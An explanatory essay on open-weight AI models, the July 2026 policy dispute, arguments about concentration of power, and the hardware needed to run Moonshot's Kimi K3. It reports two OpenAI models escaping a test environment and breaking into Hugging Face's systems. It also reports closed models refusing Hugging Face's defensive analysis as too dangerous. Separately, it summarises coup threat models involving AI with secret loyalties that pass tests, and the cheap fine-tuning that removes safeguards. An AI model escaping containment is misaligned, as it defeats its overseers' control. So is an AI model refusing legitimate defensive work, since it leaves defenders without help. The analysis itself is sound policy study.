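# Can control of advanced AI be spread across many actors safely?

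## What it means to spread control of AI

Spreading control of artificial intelligence (AI) means arranging its ownership and use so that many companies, governments, institutions and private people decide what advanced AI models do, and none of them can shut out the others. The most discussed method is publishing a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download a copy. Supporters see this as protection against domination by a single company or state. Sceptics say that a copy may be of little use to someone without the hardware to run it, and that if access does become broad, a few people may use it for attacks that the rest cannot stop in time.

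### Weights, compute and safeguards

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that does arithmetic with them. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares the weights to dials. During *training*, the model takes in vast amounts of text while an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these dials, until the model predicts text well. A computer can then load the finished weights and use them to produce answers, which is called *inference*.

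Both stages use *compute*, or computing power. For large models, most of it comes from *accelerators*, chips built for this sort of arithmetic. The American company Nvidia is the best-known seller. Copying weights costs almost nothing, but answering a question takes time on an accelerator, so serving a million people requires a great many accelerators, whether or not the weights are public.

Developers differ in how much of their models they release. Anthropic and OpenAI sell mainly *closed models*, whose weights stay on servers run by the developer or an approved host, and customers send in requests. The developer of an *open-weight model* posts the weights for download. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models whose makers also disclose the training data and training code. The distinction matters for control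 because someone who downloads an open-weight model can use and change it but cannot check how its maker shaped it. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that this is a reason for caution.

*Safeguards* are measures that stop a model from helping with harm. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for signs of abuse. Filters and monitoring are part of the developer's service, so a downloaded copy of the model lacks them. The copy keeps its trained refusals, but anyone who has the weights can remove those with further training. In a report on Chinese models written with the House select committee on China, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) put the cost of removing the safeguards from one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars' worth of compute.

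### Five powers that "control" runs together

People on both sides of the debate use "control" for at least five different things:

- *holding* the weights, which means having a copy that the maker cannot take back;
- *running* the model, on hardware that one owns or rents;
- *altering* it by further training, whether to fit it to a job or to remove its refusals;
- *serving* it to large numbers of other people, and deciding who may use the service;
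- *training its successor*, the next and stronger model.

Suppose a schoolteacher downloads Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The file is about 1.56 terabytes, small enough for an external drive, and nobody can take it back. But Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators to run the model, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here*. The teacher has only a laptop, so she cannot run her copy, retrain it or offer it to the public. She also cannot afford to build the next model. Konwinski (2026), an advocate of openness, puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. The teacher holds the weights but has none of the other four powers. She could rent the hardware, but then she would depend on its owner.

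Large companies can also have one of these powers without another. Moonshot made Kimi K3 and could do as it liked with the weights, but it lacked the power to serve new subscribers. Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) reports that the company stopped accepting them within days of the launch because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Other companies could serve the model. On the day the weights came out, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers already selling access to it through a single marketplace.

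A developer can let anyone run and modify its model and still set terms for companies that sell access to it at scale. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* allows anyone to run and modify the model, but it requires a business that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million a year, including affiliates, to sign a separate agreement before any commercial use. According to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds that threshold. A company that uses the model only internally doesn't need a separate agreement.

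Publishing a model's weights spreads the power to train a successor less than it spreads any other power. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls that he and others objected in 2016 to OpenAI's original plan to be open. They expected AI to take the form of algorithms that could simply leak, which would have made anyone with a copy a frontier laboratory. Instead, Alexander writes, people with open weights can use a model "but not improve upon it". That is a little too strong, since they can adapt the model to particular jobs. They can also use *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs and takes much less compute than training from scratch. Distillation helps followers catch up, but it does not obviously help anyone get ahead.

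### The dispute of July 2026

The current dispute began when Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Trump administration officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

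On 24 July a group of technology companies replied with an open letter organised by Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it on X. The first 25 signatories included Meta, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. None of them sold access to a closed frontier model (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, 2026). Anthropic did not sign, but Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, added their names over the following weekend. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

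The signatories ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, to pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and to treat distillation as a legitimate technique, leaving unlawful copying to targeted laws and contracts. They argue first that open models make access cheaper, increase competition, and keep customers from being locked in to one supplier. On safety, they argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves a critical technology with a handful of providers. They add that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that open models let many teams find and repair weaknesses. They concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

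The letter covers compute only briefly. The signatories ask for wider access to it for startups and researchers, and they predict that open weights will create competition among suppliers of chips and cloud services as well as among model developers. They describe open-weight models as models anyone can run on "their own infrastructure", but they do not discuss who has such infrastructure or how much of it.

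Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded in a statement the company published on 27 July. He denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, will build stronger models than the United States has and use them for lasting military superiority or repression at home. In his view, this danger is the same whether or not that government publishes its models' weights. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will not behave as their makers intended. He thinks open-weight models may carry more of these risks than closed ones, since nobody can easily monitor their use or withdraw them. But he argues that banning American businesses from using them would not help,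 because those businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

Amodei proposed three measures instead of a ban: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo safety testing before release. He agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customer control, but disagreed with their claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders.

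Amodei mentions compute several times in his statement. He writes that open weights cost nothing "besides the compute needed to run them". Distillation, he says, takes much less compute than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese developers build better models than their chip supply would otherwise allow. He bases his case for export controls on the claim that chips determine who can build the strongest models. He used compute to argue against the idea that open weights spread power only later.

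Each side stood to gain from the position it took. Nvidia profits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips, as Axios observes in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The computer scientist Yoav Artzi writes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia does best when training and deployment are spread over many actors, none of them strong enough to design its own chips. Microsoft and Google rent out computers on which customers run other companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic, both preparing to sell shares to the public, make their money by selling access to models that only they hold.

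Anthropic and OpenAI have both pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds, according to New York Times reporting cited in The Decoder. This does not necessarily contradict Amodei's denial, which concerned a ban on open-weight models as a category. He conceded that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but wrote that this had never been his goal. OpenAI signed the letter anyway, so a company's line of business only roughly predicts its public position. The motives are a reason to check each side's claims against independent evidence, but they do not show which claims are false.

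In the months that followed, the US government mostly left open models alone. On 4 August the White House told leading American AI companies that it would exempt Chinese open-weight models from its voluntary testing programme, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. In November officials still had not restricted these models, but they were considering a rule requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in the Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

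### The argument and the two objections

Stripped of its commercial and national setting, the case for open weights as a way of making AI safe runs like this:

1. Control of advanced AI in few hands is dangerous.
2. Publishing weights puts control in many hands.
3. When everyone has access to the same AI, defenders can keep up with attackers.

Therefore, spreading control by publishing weights is safe.

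The signatories of the July letter never state the argument this plainly, and given their concession about released weights, they might prefer "safer than the alternative" to "safe". But all three premises are in their text, and the conclusion needs each of them. Premise 1 gives the reason for spreading control. If premise 2 is false, publication does not achieve what premise 1 calls for. Premise 3 has to hold for every threat big enough to matter, so one serious exception would refute it.

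Premise 1 is the least disputed, though Brookings and Amodei worry about different actors. Brookings warns that a market with only a handful of closed providers would mean an "overconcentration of power", while Amodei most fears a single state pulling ahead of the rest.

The objection to premise 2 is that publishing a model's weights does not spread compute. In a later exchange on X, archived by the newsletter The Code, Amodei wrote that AI is "structurally" a technology that concentrates power. He granted that open weights help somewhat, but said they mostly shift the concentration towards whoever has the most compute and chips, roughly the frontier laboratories and perhaps the hardware providers. Xataka's *La IA tiende a concentrar el poder* reports that his colleague Sholto Douglas argued in the same exchange that even fully open models do not cure inequality while a few well-funded laboratories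 own the compute. In terms of the five powers, publication lets others hold the weights and gives them permission to run and alter them, but it does not provide the accelerators needed to serve a model to millions of people or to train the next one.

One objection to premise 3 is that some threats may be *attacker-dominant*, meaning that defenders with the same technology and far more money still could not keep the harm tolerable. Amodei gives biology as a possible example. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while the defence would take years even if all went well. He presents this as a question to test before release and gives no measurements.

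Supporters of open weights draw their best example from computer security. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first asked closed models to help analyse the attack, but they refused much of the work as too dangerous, so it used an open-weight model instead. This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need models whose use no company can restrict, but it is little evidence about the risks from biological viruses.

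One can also defend open weights without premise 3. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander, who calls himself neutral, expects the first AI-assisted attacks to be small and to provoke a fierce political reaction, so governments would clamp down long before mass-casualty attacks became common. On this view, society can wait and see. He concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that a small warning attack might never come.

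The two objections can both be right, which would be the worst case for open weights. A company or state that wants to dominate others has to run AI on an enormous scale, whereas an attacker may need to succeed only once. Publishing the weights could therefore give attackers a capability they lacked without weakening the owners of compute. But if serious attacks also need a great deal of compute, the scarcity of compute that undermines premise 2 would hold attackers back too.

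## Why people want control of AI spread widely

### OpenAI's founding idea and the reply to it

Elon Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not want Google to control advanced AI. Google had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind the year before, and Musk had failed to raise the money to stop the sale. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) describes a dinner in Palo Alto at which the two men discussed whether a few AI systems run by large corporations would be safer than many independent ones. They decided that many would be safer because competing systems would keep one another in check. Musk wanted something like Linux, the operating system that anyone may copy and change.

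OpenAI's founders wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" in their announcement, which Conn reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (2015). The same wording appears in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). The copy now on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015) lacks the word "safely".

The journalist Steven Levy asked the founders whether their plan would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most humans are good and together restrain the few who are not, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He was more afraid of one AI far stronger than all the others, with nothing to counter it if it or its owner went wrong. His answer combines the claim that wide access protects people from a tyrant with the claim that it protects them from criminals. A person can accept the claim about tyrants (premise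 1) and doubt the claim about criminals (premise 3).

Six days after the announcement, Scott Alexander replied in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is sure of it, and Dr. Amoral, who is faster because he skips the testing. People had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give him a large lead. But if Dr. Good publishes his work as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace. Alexander thought this would be disastrous if AI went from modest to superhuman ability in a very short time (a "hard takeoff") and it was difficult to make such an AI do what its designers intend. He granted that OpenAI's plan would make sense if progress were slow and control easy.

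Alexander also attacked premise 1 directly. If AI improves slowly, he argued, the government will notice a company that has become, say, a quarter as powerful as itself, and will break it up or regulate it. If AI improves so fast that its owner could defeat the army before anyone reacted, then Dr. Evil is a real danger and nobody should give him the research. Alexander saw no reason to publish in either case. He added that even rule by Google would be a small evil compared with human extinction.

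This dilemma holds only if the government is an outside check on whoever is gathering power. Alexander did not consider officials who use AI to escape the checks on their own power, or a government and a company that do so together. Most recent work on concentration of power is about those cases.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, accepted that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. But he argued that it also makes the race closer, so the leader cannot pause for long without being overtaken. If adding proper controls to a finished system takes six months, a developer with a three-month lead must either skip the controls or lose the lead.

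Bostrom modeled how openness changes the odds between large and small teams, though he called the model too simple to be realistic. Each researcher finds any given key idea at random, at a rate of *r* per year, and building advanced AI takes *k* such ideas. A team of *n* people working for *y* years finds any given idea with probability 1 − e^(−*rny*), and finds all *k* with probability (1 − e^(−*rny*))^*k*. If each idea would take one researcher a century on average and the race lasts ten years, a lone researcher has about a 10% chance of finding any one idea, and a team of ten has about 63%. If AI requires five ideas and both work in secret, the team is roughly 13,000 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If four of the ideas are already public, the team is only 6.6 times as likely. Openness therefore helps small groups a great deal, provided that ideas are what they lack.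 Bostrom noted that once everyone has the same algorithms, the remaining differences come mainly from computing power and data.

OpenAI's leaders soon moved towards Alexander's position. In an early email that Willison (2024) reproduced, Ilya Sutskever, then the research director, conceded that publishing everything could help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from the results, and thought it was fine not to share the science. OpenAI's mission page came to promise wide distribution of the *benefits* of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. That promise is much weaker than the founders' original one, because people can benefit from AI, for example by getting a better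 drug, without having any of the five powers over it.

When OpenAI wrote its charter in 2018, it still published most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this. That year it also deleted a line about openly sharing its "plans and capabilities" from the mission statement in its tax filings, as Willison found by comparing the texts. Musk broke with OpenAI the same year, after its team refused to let him fold it into Tesla. Altman then set up a for-profit arm and raised money from Microsoft. OpenAI had promised in the charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. It dropped that promise when it rewrote its principles, according to the commentary *Their principles*. In the new principles, OpenAI does commit to not concentrating AI power in any single entity, including itself, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI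 Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years*.

None of this shows that the founding idea was wrong, since an organisation can abandon a sound idea because it needs money. Alexander has softened his position because he had not foreseen in 2015 how much would depend on compute. In August 2026, he wrote in Astral Codex Ten that if AI becomes central to life, open weights might determine whether people enter that future as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

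### How a small group could take power and keep it

The modern argument against concentrating power starts from how much help powerful people need. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate (Hadshar, 2025, *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours). Dictators need soldiers, police and clerks. These people can all refuse, strike, resign or talk to a journalist, so anyone who wants to do something big has to persuade many others that it is at least tolerable.

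AI could remove that need. Hadshar cites an estimate by leading AI researchers that there is a 50% chance AI will be able to do every human task by 2047, and notes that several company heads expect this much sooner. But a would-be ruler would only need to automate the jobs of people who could stop him, such as soldiers, security staff, and the engineers who would notice that someone had tampered with a model.

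Not everyone would have equal access to the new labour. Companies already use some models internally without releasing them. If AI becomes good enough to do AI research, the first developer with such AI may improve its systems faster than its rivals can and turn a small lead into a large one. Hadshar treats this acceleration as a serious possibility but says it could also peter out. Without it, competitors would catch up and the rest of the argument would be much weaker.

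A group with a large lead in AI would have several ways to take over a state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three conditions that would make a coup easier: AI systems that are loyal to a leader personally instead of to the law; AI systems with secret loyalties, which behave normally in tests but serve someone else; and exclusive access by a few people to AI abilities useful in a coup, such as planning and hacking. A head of state could use personally loyal military AI to carry out illegal orders. Secret loyalties would suit an executive whose company sells models to the government. They could also persist, because officials might use compromised models to build the next generation.

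Hadshar also describes slower routes. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its government would have less reason to look after citizens whose work no longer funded it. An AI monopolist that grew faster than everyone else for long enough could become richer than the rest of the world combined. People who rely on AI for advice could struggle to notice any of this if the advice favoured the company that built the AI. The scenario in an interview with 80,000 Hours is a country that still holds elections and whose voters are content because they are getting richer, while a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment behind the scenes.

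Keeping power might be easier than taking it. Strikes don't hurt a ruler whose economy runs without workers, and an uprising has little chance against an automated army. AI systems could also keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator dies. Hadshar cites the Khmer Rouge, who killed a quarter of all Cambodians in four years, as an example of what unchecked rule can lead to. She thinks even a benevolent ruler would be a loss, since fewer people's values would shape the future and nobody could correct the ruler's moral blind spots.

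There is good historical evidence that rulers depend on cooperation and that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup. The claims about AI are forecasts based on a mechanism, and no one has yet seized a government this way. Hadshar lists several reasons why it might never happen. Coups in mature democracies almost never occur. People who are powerful today have a strong interest in stopping newcomers, if they can tell what is going on. Someone who suspects that his AI systems might turn on him may not dare to use them for a coup. She concludes that extreme concentration of power is far from guaranteed, though likely enough to be very concerning. That seems fair, and it is enough for premise 1, because a modest chance of permanent dictatorship is a good reason for precautions.

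### Reasons that do not depend on a coup

People who find all this too speculative have other reasons to want AI spread widely. The most familiar is market power, since a company with few rivals can charge more and offer less. Alexander answered in 2015 that people had been terrified of Microsoft too, and then Apple and Google outcompeted it. That is reassuring only if new competitors can afford to enter, and training a frontier model costs billions of dollars. Still, high costs need not lead to a monopoly. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note discussed below, points out that if revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, two developers can split the market and both make money.

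A company or a government can also decide to cut customers off. Konwinski cites an Anthropic policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to people who appeared to be using it to train competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to the company's assumption that it had the right to set it. Governments can act just as abruptly. The measures against Chinese models that Trump administration officials discussed in July 2026 would have disrupted American businesses that had done nothing wrong. Public weights give real protection against such decisions, but only to a business with its own hardware.

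Another worry, shared by the signatories of the July letter, is that dependence on a few closed models creates single points of failure. If half the hospitals in a country use one model and it breaks, they all have the problem at once. But publishing weights could make this worse. Bostrom pointed out that open development makes it easier for everyone to build on the same code, so that many apparently independent systems contain the same flaw. A thousand companies running adapted copies of one Chinese model quite possibly share a hidden defect. Using models with different origins protects against shared failures, and several closed developers could also supply such models.

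Konwinski's last argument is about safety research. He says medicine and aviation became safer because many competent people were free to look for mistakes, whereas universities now have almost no access to the most advanced AI systems. He is right that a company checking its own work will miss things. Public weights help only partly, because researchers can study the internals of a model they have downloaded but not those of a stronger one that a competing company keeps private. Studying that one would require the owner's permission or a law granting them access.

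### One project or several

If concentration of power is dangerous, it should matter a great deal whether the West has one AGI project or several. Some governance proposals would merge Western development into a single project, probably overseen by the US government. The Forethought note compares the effects of a single project and of several competing ones on racing, security and concentration of power.

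A single Western project would have no Western rivals to race, which should reduce the pressure to skimp on safety. This is the best argument for having fewer developers. The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that OpenAI made DeepMind more dangerous by becoming a credible competitor. Forethought's researchers accept the general point but expect the gain from having one project to be limited, because regulation could slow several companies down, teams inside one project could still race each other, and competitors sometimes outdo one another on safety and expose each other's failings.

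They find the effect on competition with China much harder to predict. Pooling all Western computing power might lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time to stop and test. But China might respond by pooling its own. A large government project might also be slow, and after years of promising to beat China, the project's leaders might find it politically impossible to pause.

The effect on security is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to guard and could draw on government protection, so its weights should be harder to steal. But it would also be a more tempting target, and foreign intelligence services might attack it sooner and with more effort. If it grew very large, it would also have more staff and buildings that attackers could exploit. Forethought's researchers think that, on balance, a single project is more likely to reduce thefts by minor groups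 than thefts by China, which has the skill and motive to persist.

They are more definite about power. A single project would have no competitor with the expertise to catch it misbehaving, and no commercial reason to sell its best models to anyone else. It would also be closer to the government, because the president can give each project more attention when there are fewer of them. Rules could offset some of this, for example by requiring the project to let other companies adapt and sell its models. But a project that had become powerful enough could ignore such rules more easily than it could get rid of rivals.

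The researchers call their overall answer "very unclear", but their best guess is that a single project would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. They assume that regulating competition between Western companies is feasible and that the US government could protect several projects well enough, though they acknowledge that they are not security experts. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do, and they have not modelled the trade-off between that risk and the risk of dictatorship. Someone who thinks such a catastrophe is much likelier, and that racing is its main cause, could accept their reasoning and still prefer one project. Hadshar works at Forethought, so her profile and this comparison should not count as independent support for each other.

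Several strong actors will not necessarily restrain one another. They may gain more by cooperating against everyone else. They may also fight each other. Hadshar acknowledges that the risk of war between great powers would disappear if one country held all the power, but she replies that the struggle to become that country could be the most dangerous period of all. Bostrom worried that the more independent actors there are, the harder it is for them to agree on anything, including a pause. Some people go further and argue that a monopoly would be justified if there were weapons no defence could match.

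### What would check a dominant actor

In all these accounts, a small group succeeds because nobody else can both find out what it is doing and stop it. Doing both takes more than the use of an AI model. An auditor looking for secret loyalties needs a model good enough to find them and enough computing power to run it. A legislature needs expert advice that does not come from the company under investigation, and the legal authority to act on it. Even a formal veto may prove weak. OpenAI's nonprofit board has a safety committee that can supposedly halt the release of a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against the company's restructuring, considers this the critical power the nonprofit kept, but the committee might not be able to use it against a company that did not want to stop.

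Hadshar and her colleagues therefore aim most of their remedies at institutions that could act on what they learn. Hadshar suggests sharing the best models with bodies such as Congress and independent auditors when it is unsafe to share them with everybody, and building data centres in democracies outside the United States. Forethought's researchers suggest making the leading developer sell rival projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. The buyers would be organisations that can run the weights and build on them.

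An invented scenario in Hadshar's profile shows how access to AI might achieve little on its own. A company called Apex and its competitor Paradox want to merge, which would give them 60% of the compute used for AI in the United States. The president proposes to block the merger. Ordinary citizens ask their personal AI advisers about it, but most of the advisers are weaker versions of Apex's or Paradox's models, and they give persuasive arguments that the merger is in the national interest. An open-weight adviser from another source might have given people a more honest answer. But Apex would still hold three of the nine seats on the council that oversees American AI, and the president would still receive the council's forecasts of economic collapse, which were produced by systems running on Apex's technology.

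## What it takes to run a large model whose weights are public

An AI adviser that no AI company controls still has to run on somebody's hardware. The hardware it needs depends mainly on the model's size, and the best open-weight models are very large. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training and a more efficient way of handling long texts, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models, and 13th overall, on Agent Arena, which compares models by how well they perform in real users' sessions. Both models have 2.8 trillion *parameters*, another word for weights, so they need roughly the same hardware.

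### Why all the weights must be in memory

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, according to Moonshot AI's model card. This design is called a *mixture of experts*. Each of K3's 93 layers except one contains 896 small networks, the "experts", and a router that picks 16 of them for each token. The next token may need a different 16, and the router doesn't pick them until the token reaches the layer, so all 896 have to be kept ready in memory. K3 therefore does about as much arithmetic as a model with 104 billion parameters but needs as much memory as one with 2.8 trillion.

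At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights would fill 5.6 terabytes (TB). Moonshot trained K3 to work with most of its weights rounded to 4 bits (half a byte), which reduces the total to about 1.4 TB. The published files are somewhat larger. Hyperstack, a company that rents out accelerators, measured them at 1,560.94 gigabytes (GB) in its guide *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026).

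The dimensions on the model card explain the difference. The experts hold about 2.72 trillion parameters, which would take up 1,360 GB on their own. Each block of 32 parameters also shares a small scaling number, which brings the experts to about 1,446 GB. A summary of Moonshot AI's technical report gives the model's total as 2.78 trillion parameters, which leaves about 56 billion outside the experts. Every token uses these 56 billion, and at two bytes each they add 111 GB, for a total of about 1,558 GB.

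Eight accelerators with 192 GB of memory each have 1,536 GB in total, about 25 GB too little to hold the model. Eight with 288 GB each have 2,304 GB, which leaves about 740 GB free. The model needs part of this space for its working notes on each conversation. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of a free program for serving models, K3 barely fits in a machine with eight of Nvidia's 288 GB B300 accelerators. It needs at least 16 of the B200, which has less memory. Eight of AMD's MI355X accelerators also work, so Nvidia is not the only possible supplier.

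Hyperstack ran K3 on older H100 accelerators, which have 80 GB of memory each. The way it split the model required the number of accelerators to divide evenly into two of the model's dimensions. Sixteen had too little memory, and the next number that worked was 32. Once the weights were loaded, the server had room for about 140,000 tokens of conversation, shared among all its users. That was too little for a conversation of a million tokens, the full context that Hyperstack advertises.

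### Why serving many people is cheaper per answer

An accelerator must read weights from its memory before calculating with them, and when it generates text for one user, the reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. For each token, K3's accelerators read the 111 GB of weights that every token uses and about 26 GB of selected experts, for a total of about 137 GB. With *batching*, the server works on the next token of many conversations at once, reading each weight once and applying it to every conversation that needs it.

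The 111 GB is the same for everyone, so sharing it helps even a small group. The experts are harder to share because different conversations need different ones. If the router spreads its choices evenly, the chance that *n* tokens all miss a given expert is (1 − 16/896)^*n*. On average, each layer must then read 896 × (1 − (55/56)^*n*) experts. Adding the shared weights gives these approximate figures:

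| Conversations at once | Read from memory per step | Read per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 137 GB | 137 GB |
| 10 | 350 GB | 35 GB |
| 100 | 1,320 GB | 13 GB |
| 1,000 | 1,560 GB | 1.6 GB |

A server handling a thousand conversations at once reads nearly 90 times less data per token than one handling a single conversation. The cost per token falls by less than that, because each conversation still needs its own arithmetic and memory, and the accelerators must exchange more data. The saving is still large, and it is the main reason a busy host can charge less than it would cost someone to run a private copy.

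Hosts can fill their batches more easily when customers are willing to wait. Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing* lists non-urgent bulk jobs at 60% of the standard rate. Doubleword, which also hosts Moonshot AI's model, charges $15 per million output tokens for immediate answers and $7.50 for answers within a day.

Batching also helps explain why Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for efficient service, although the model can run on fewer. The weights take up about two-thirds of the memory on eight B300s but less than a tenth on 64, which leaves room for far more conversations. Each accelerator also needs to store only 14 experts per layer instead of 112.

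In almost every layer, the data for each token must travel to the accelerators that hold its experts and back. Ordinary network cables are slow for this, so Moonshot AI recommends "supernodes", large groups of accelerators joined by very fast links. Even so, a host must choose between answering each user faster and serving more users. vLLM's developers found that splitting each layer across a few accelerators gives individuals faster answers but leaves less room for conversations. Spreading the experts over many accelerators serves more people, though the network may slow each person's answers. The developers' set-up instructions for Moonshot AI's model call for several machines under production traffic.

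### Buying or renting the hardware

Sellers usually quote prices for eight-accelerator servers on request, so public figures are rough. One user's estimate on the discussion page for Moonshot AI's model works out at $25,000 to $40,000 per H100. At that price, the 32 cards in Hyperstack's set-up would cost between $800,000 and $1.28 million. Eight B300s would cost at least $320,000 if each costs $40,000 or more. Either way, the buyer also has to pay for the rest of the machine, electricity, cooling and staff to maintain it.

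Such hardware runs K3 quickly. vLLM's developers got 118 tokens per second, or several hundred characters of English each second, for a single user on 16 accelerators of the B300's generation. They reached 370 tokens per second with *speculative decoding*, in which a small helper model guesses the next few tokens and K3 checks the guesses in one pass. An eight-accelerator machine would probably be slower.

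The owner of a server gets more control than any other user. Nobody else sees the requests, and no supplier can withdraw the model or change it without notice. The owner can also alter the model, but retraining all of it takes much more memory than running it, so a machine with just enough memory to run K3 would be too small. Methods that adjust only a small set of added weights need less memory than full retraining.

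Renting avoids the large upfront payment. In July 2026 Hyperstack charged $64 an hour for 32 H100s, or about $46,000 for a month of continuous use. That price was for *spot* capacity, which means spare machines that the owner can take back when another customer needs them. Copying the files to the four machines took 32 minutes, and the model was answering questions 11 minutes after the software started. That is quick for a model of this size, though Hyperstack has an interest in making it look easy.

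A person who rents these machines alone pays far more per answer than a host's customer does. At 118 tokens per second, which the older cards would probably not reach, one user would receive about 425,000 tokens an hour at roughly $150 per million, ten times the usual price of K3's output. To bring the cost down to $15 per million, the machines would have to generate almost 1,200 tokens per second continuously. A company with steady work for them might manage this, but a small office with occasional questions would not.

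People who rent machines to run the model have most of an owner's powers during the rental. They choose the software, can adapt the model and don't have to send their questions to an AI company. But they depend on the machines' owner, who can raise the price or refuse to renew. If that happens, they can take the weights elsewhere.

### Paying a host by the token

For most people, the practical choice is to pay a company that already runs the model. Moonshot launched K3 at $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million tokens of output. Willison counted seven other providers on the day the weights were released and noted that most charged the same. Moonshot charges $2 and $10 for K3.1 Pro, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. At these prices, giving the model 100,000 tokens of documents and getting 10,000 tokens back costs 45 cents with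 K3 and 30 cents with K3.1 Pro.

Moonshot also sells a version of K3.1 Pro that generates text two to three times as fast. Customers need only an ordinary computer, and they share the savings from batching without having to find a thousand other users.

In return, customers give up most of the control. The host receives their requests and can monitor them, refuse them or close the account. It also decides whether to offer retraining. But unlike a closed model, an open-weight model can be offered by several competing hosts. If one host becomes too expensive or too strict, the customer can move to another without changing models.

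Moonshot closed its older K2 models to new customers on 31 October 2026 and plans to retire them by the end of December. It has told companies that built their products on its service to prepare to move. But a company that runs its own copy of the K2 weights can keep using them for as long as its hardware works, and another host could keep selling access if it found enough demand.

### Running a slow copy on cheap hardware

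People without a data centre can reduce the hardware they need by compressing the model further or by giving up speed. Unsloth, a company that makes software for running and adapting open models, publishes compressed copies. Its smallest copy of Moonshot AI's K3 stores many of the weights in about one bit each and takes up roughly 594 GB, 62% less than the original. Unsloth reports that this copy's most likely next token matches the full model's about 79% of the time, a measure called "top-1 accuracy". A copy at about two bits takes up 861 GB and matches about 90% of the time.

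A different token is not always a mistake, since there are many good ways to write a sentence, but small differences can add up over a long programming job. A buyer cannot tell from these percentages how much worse the copy will be at real work.

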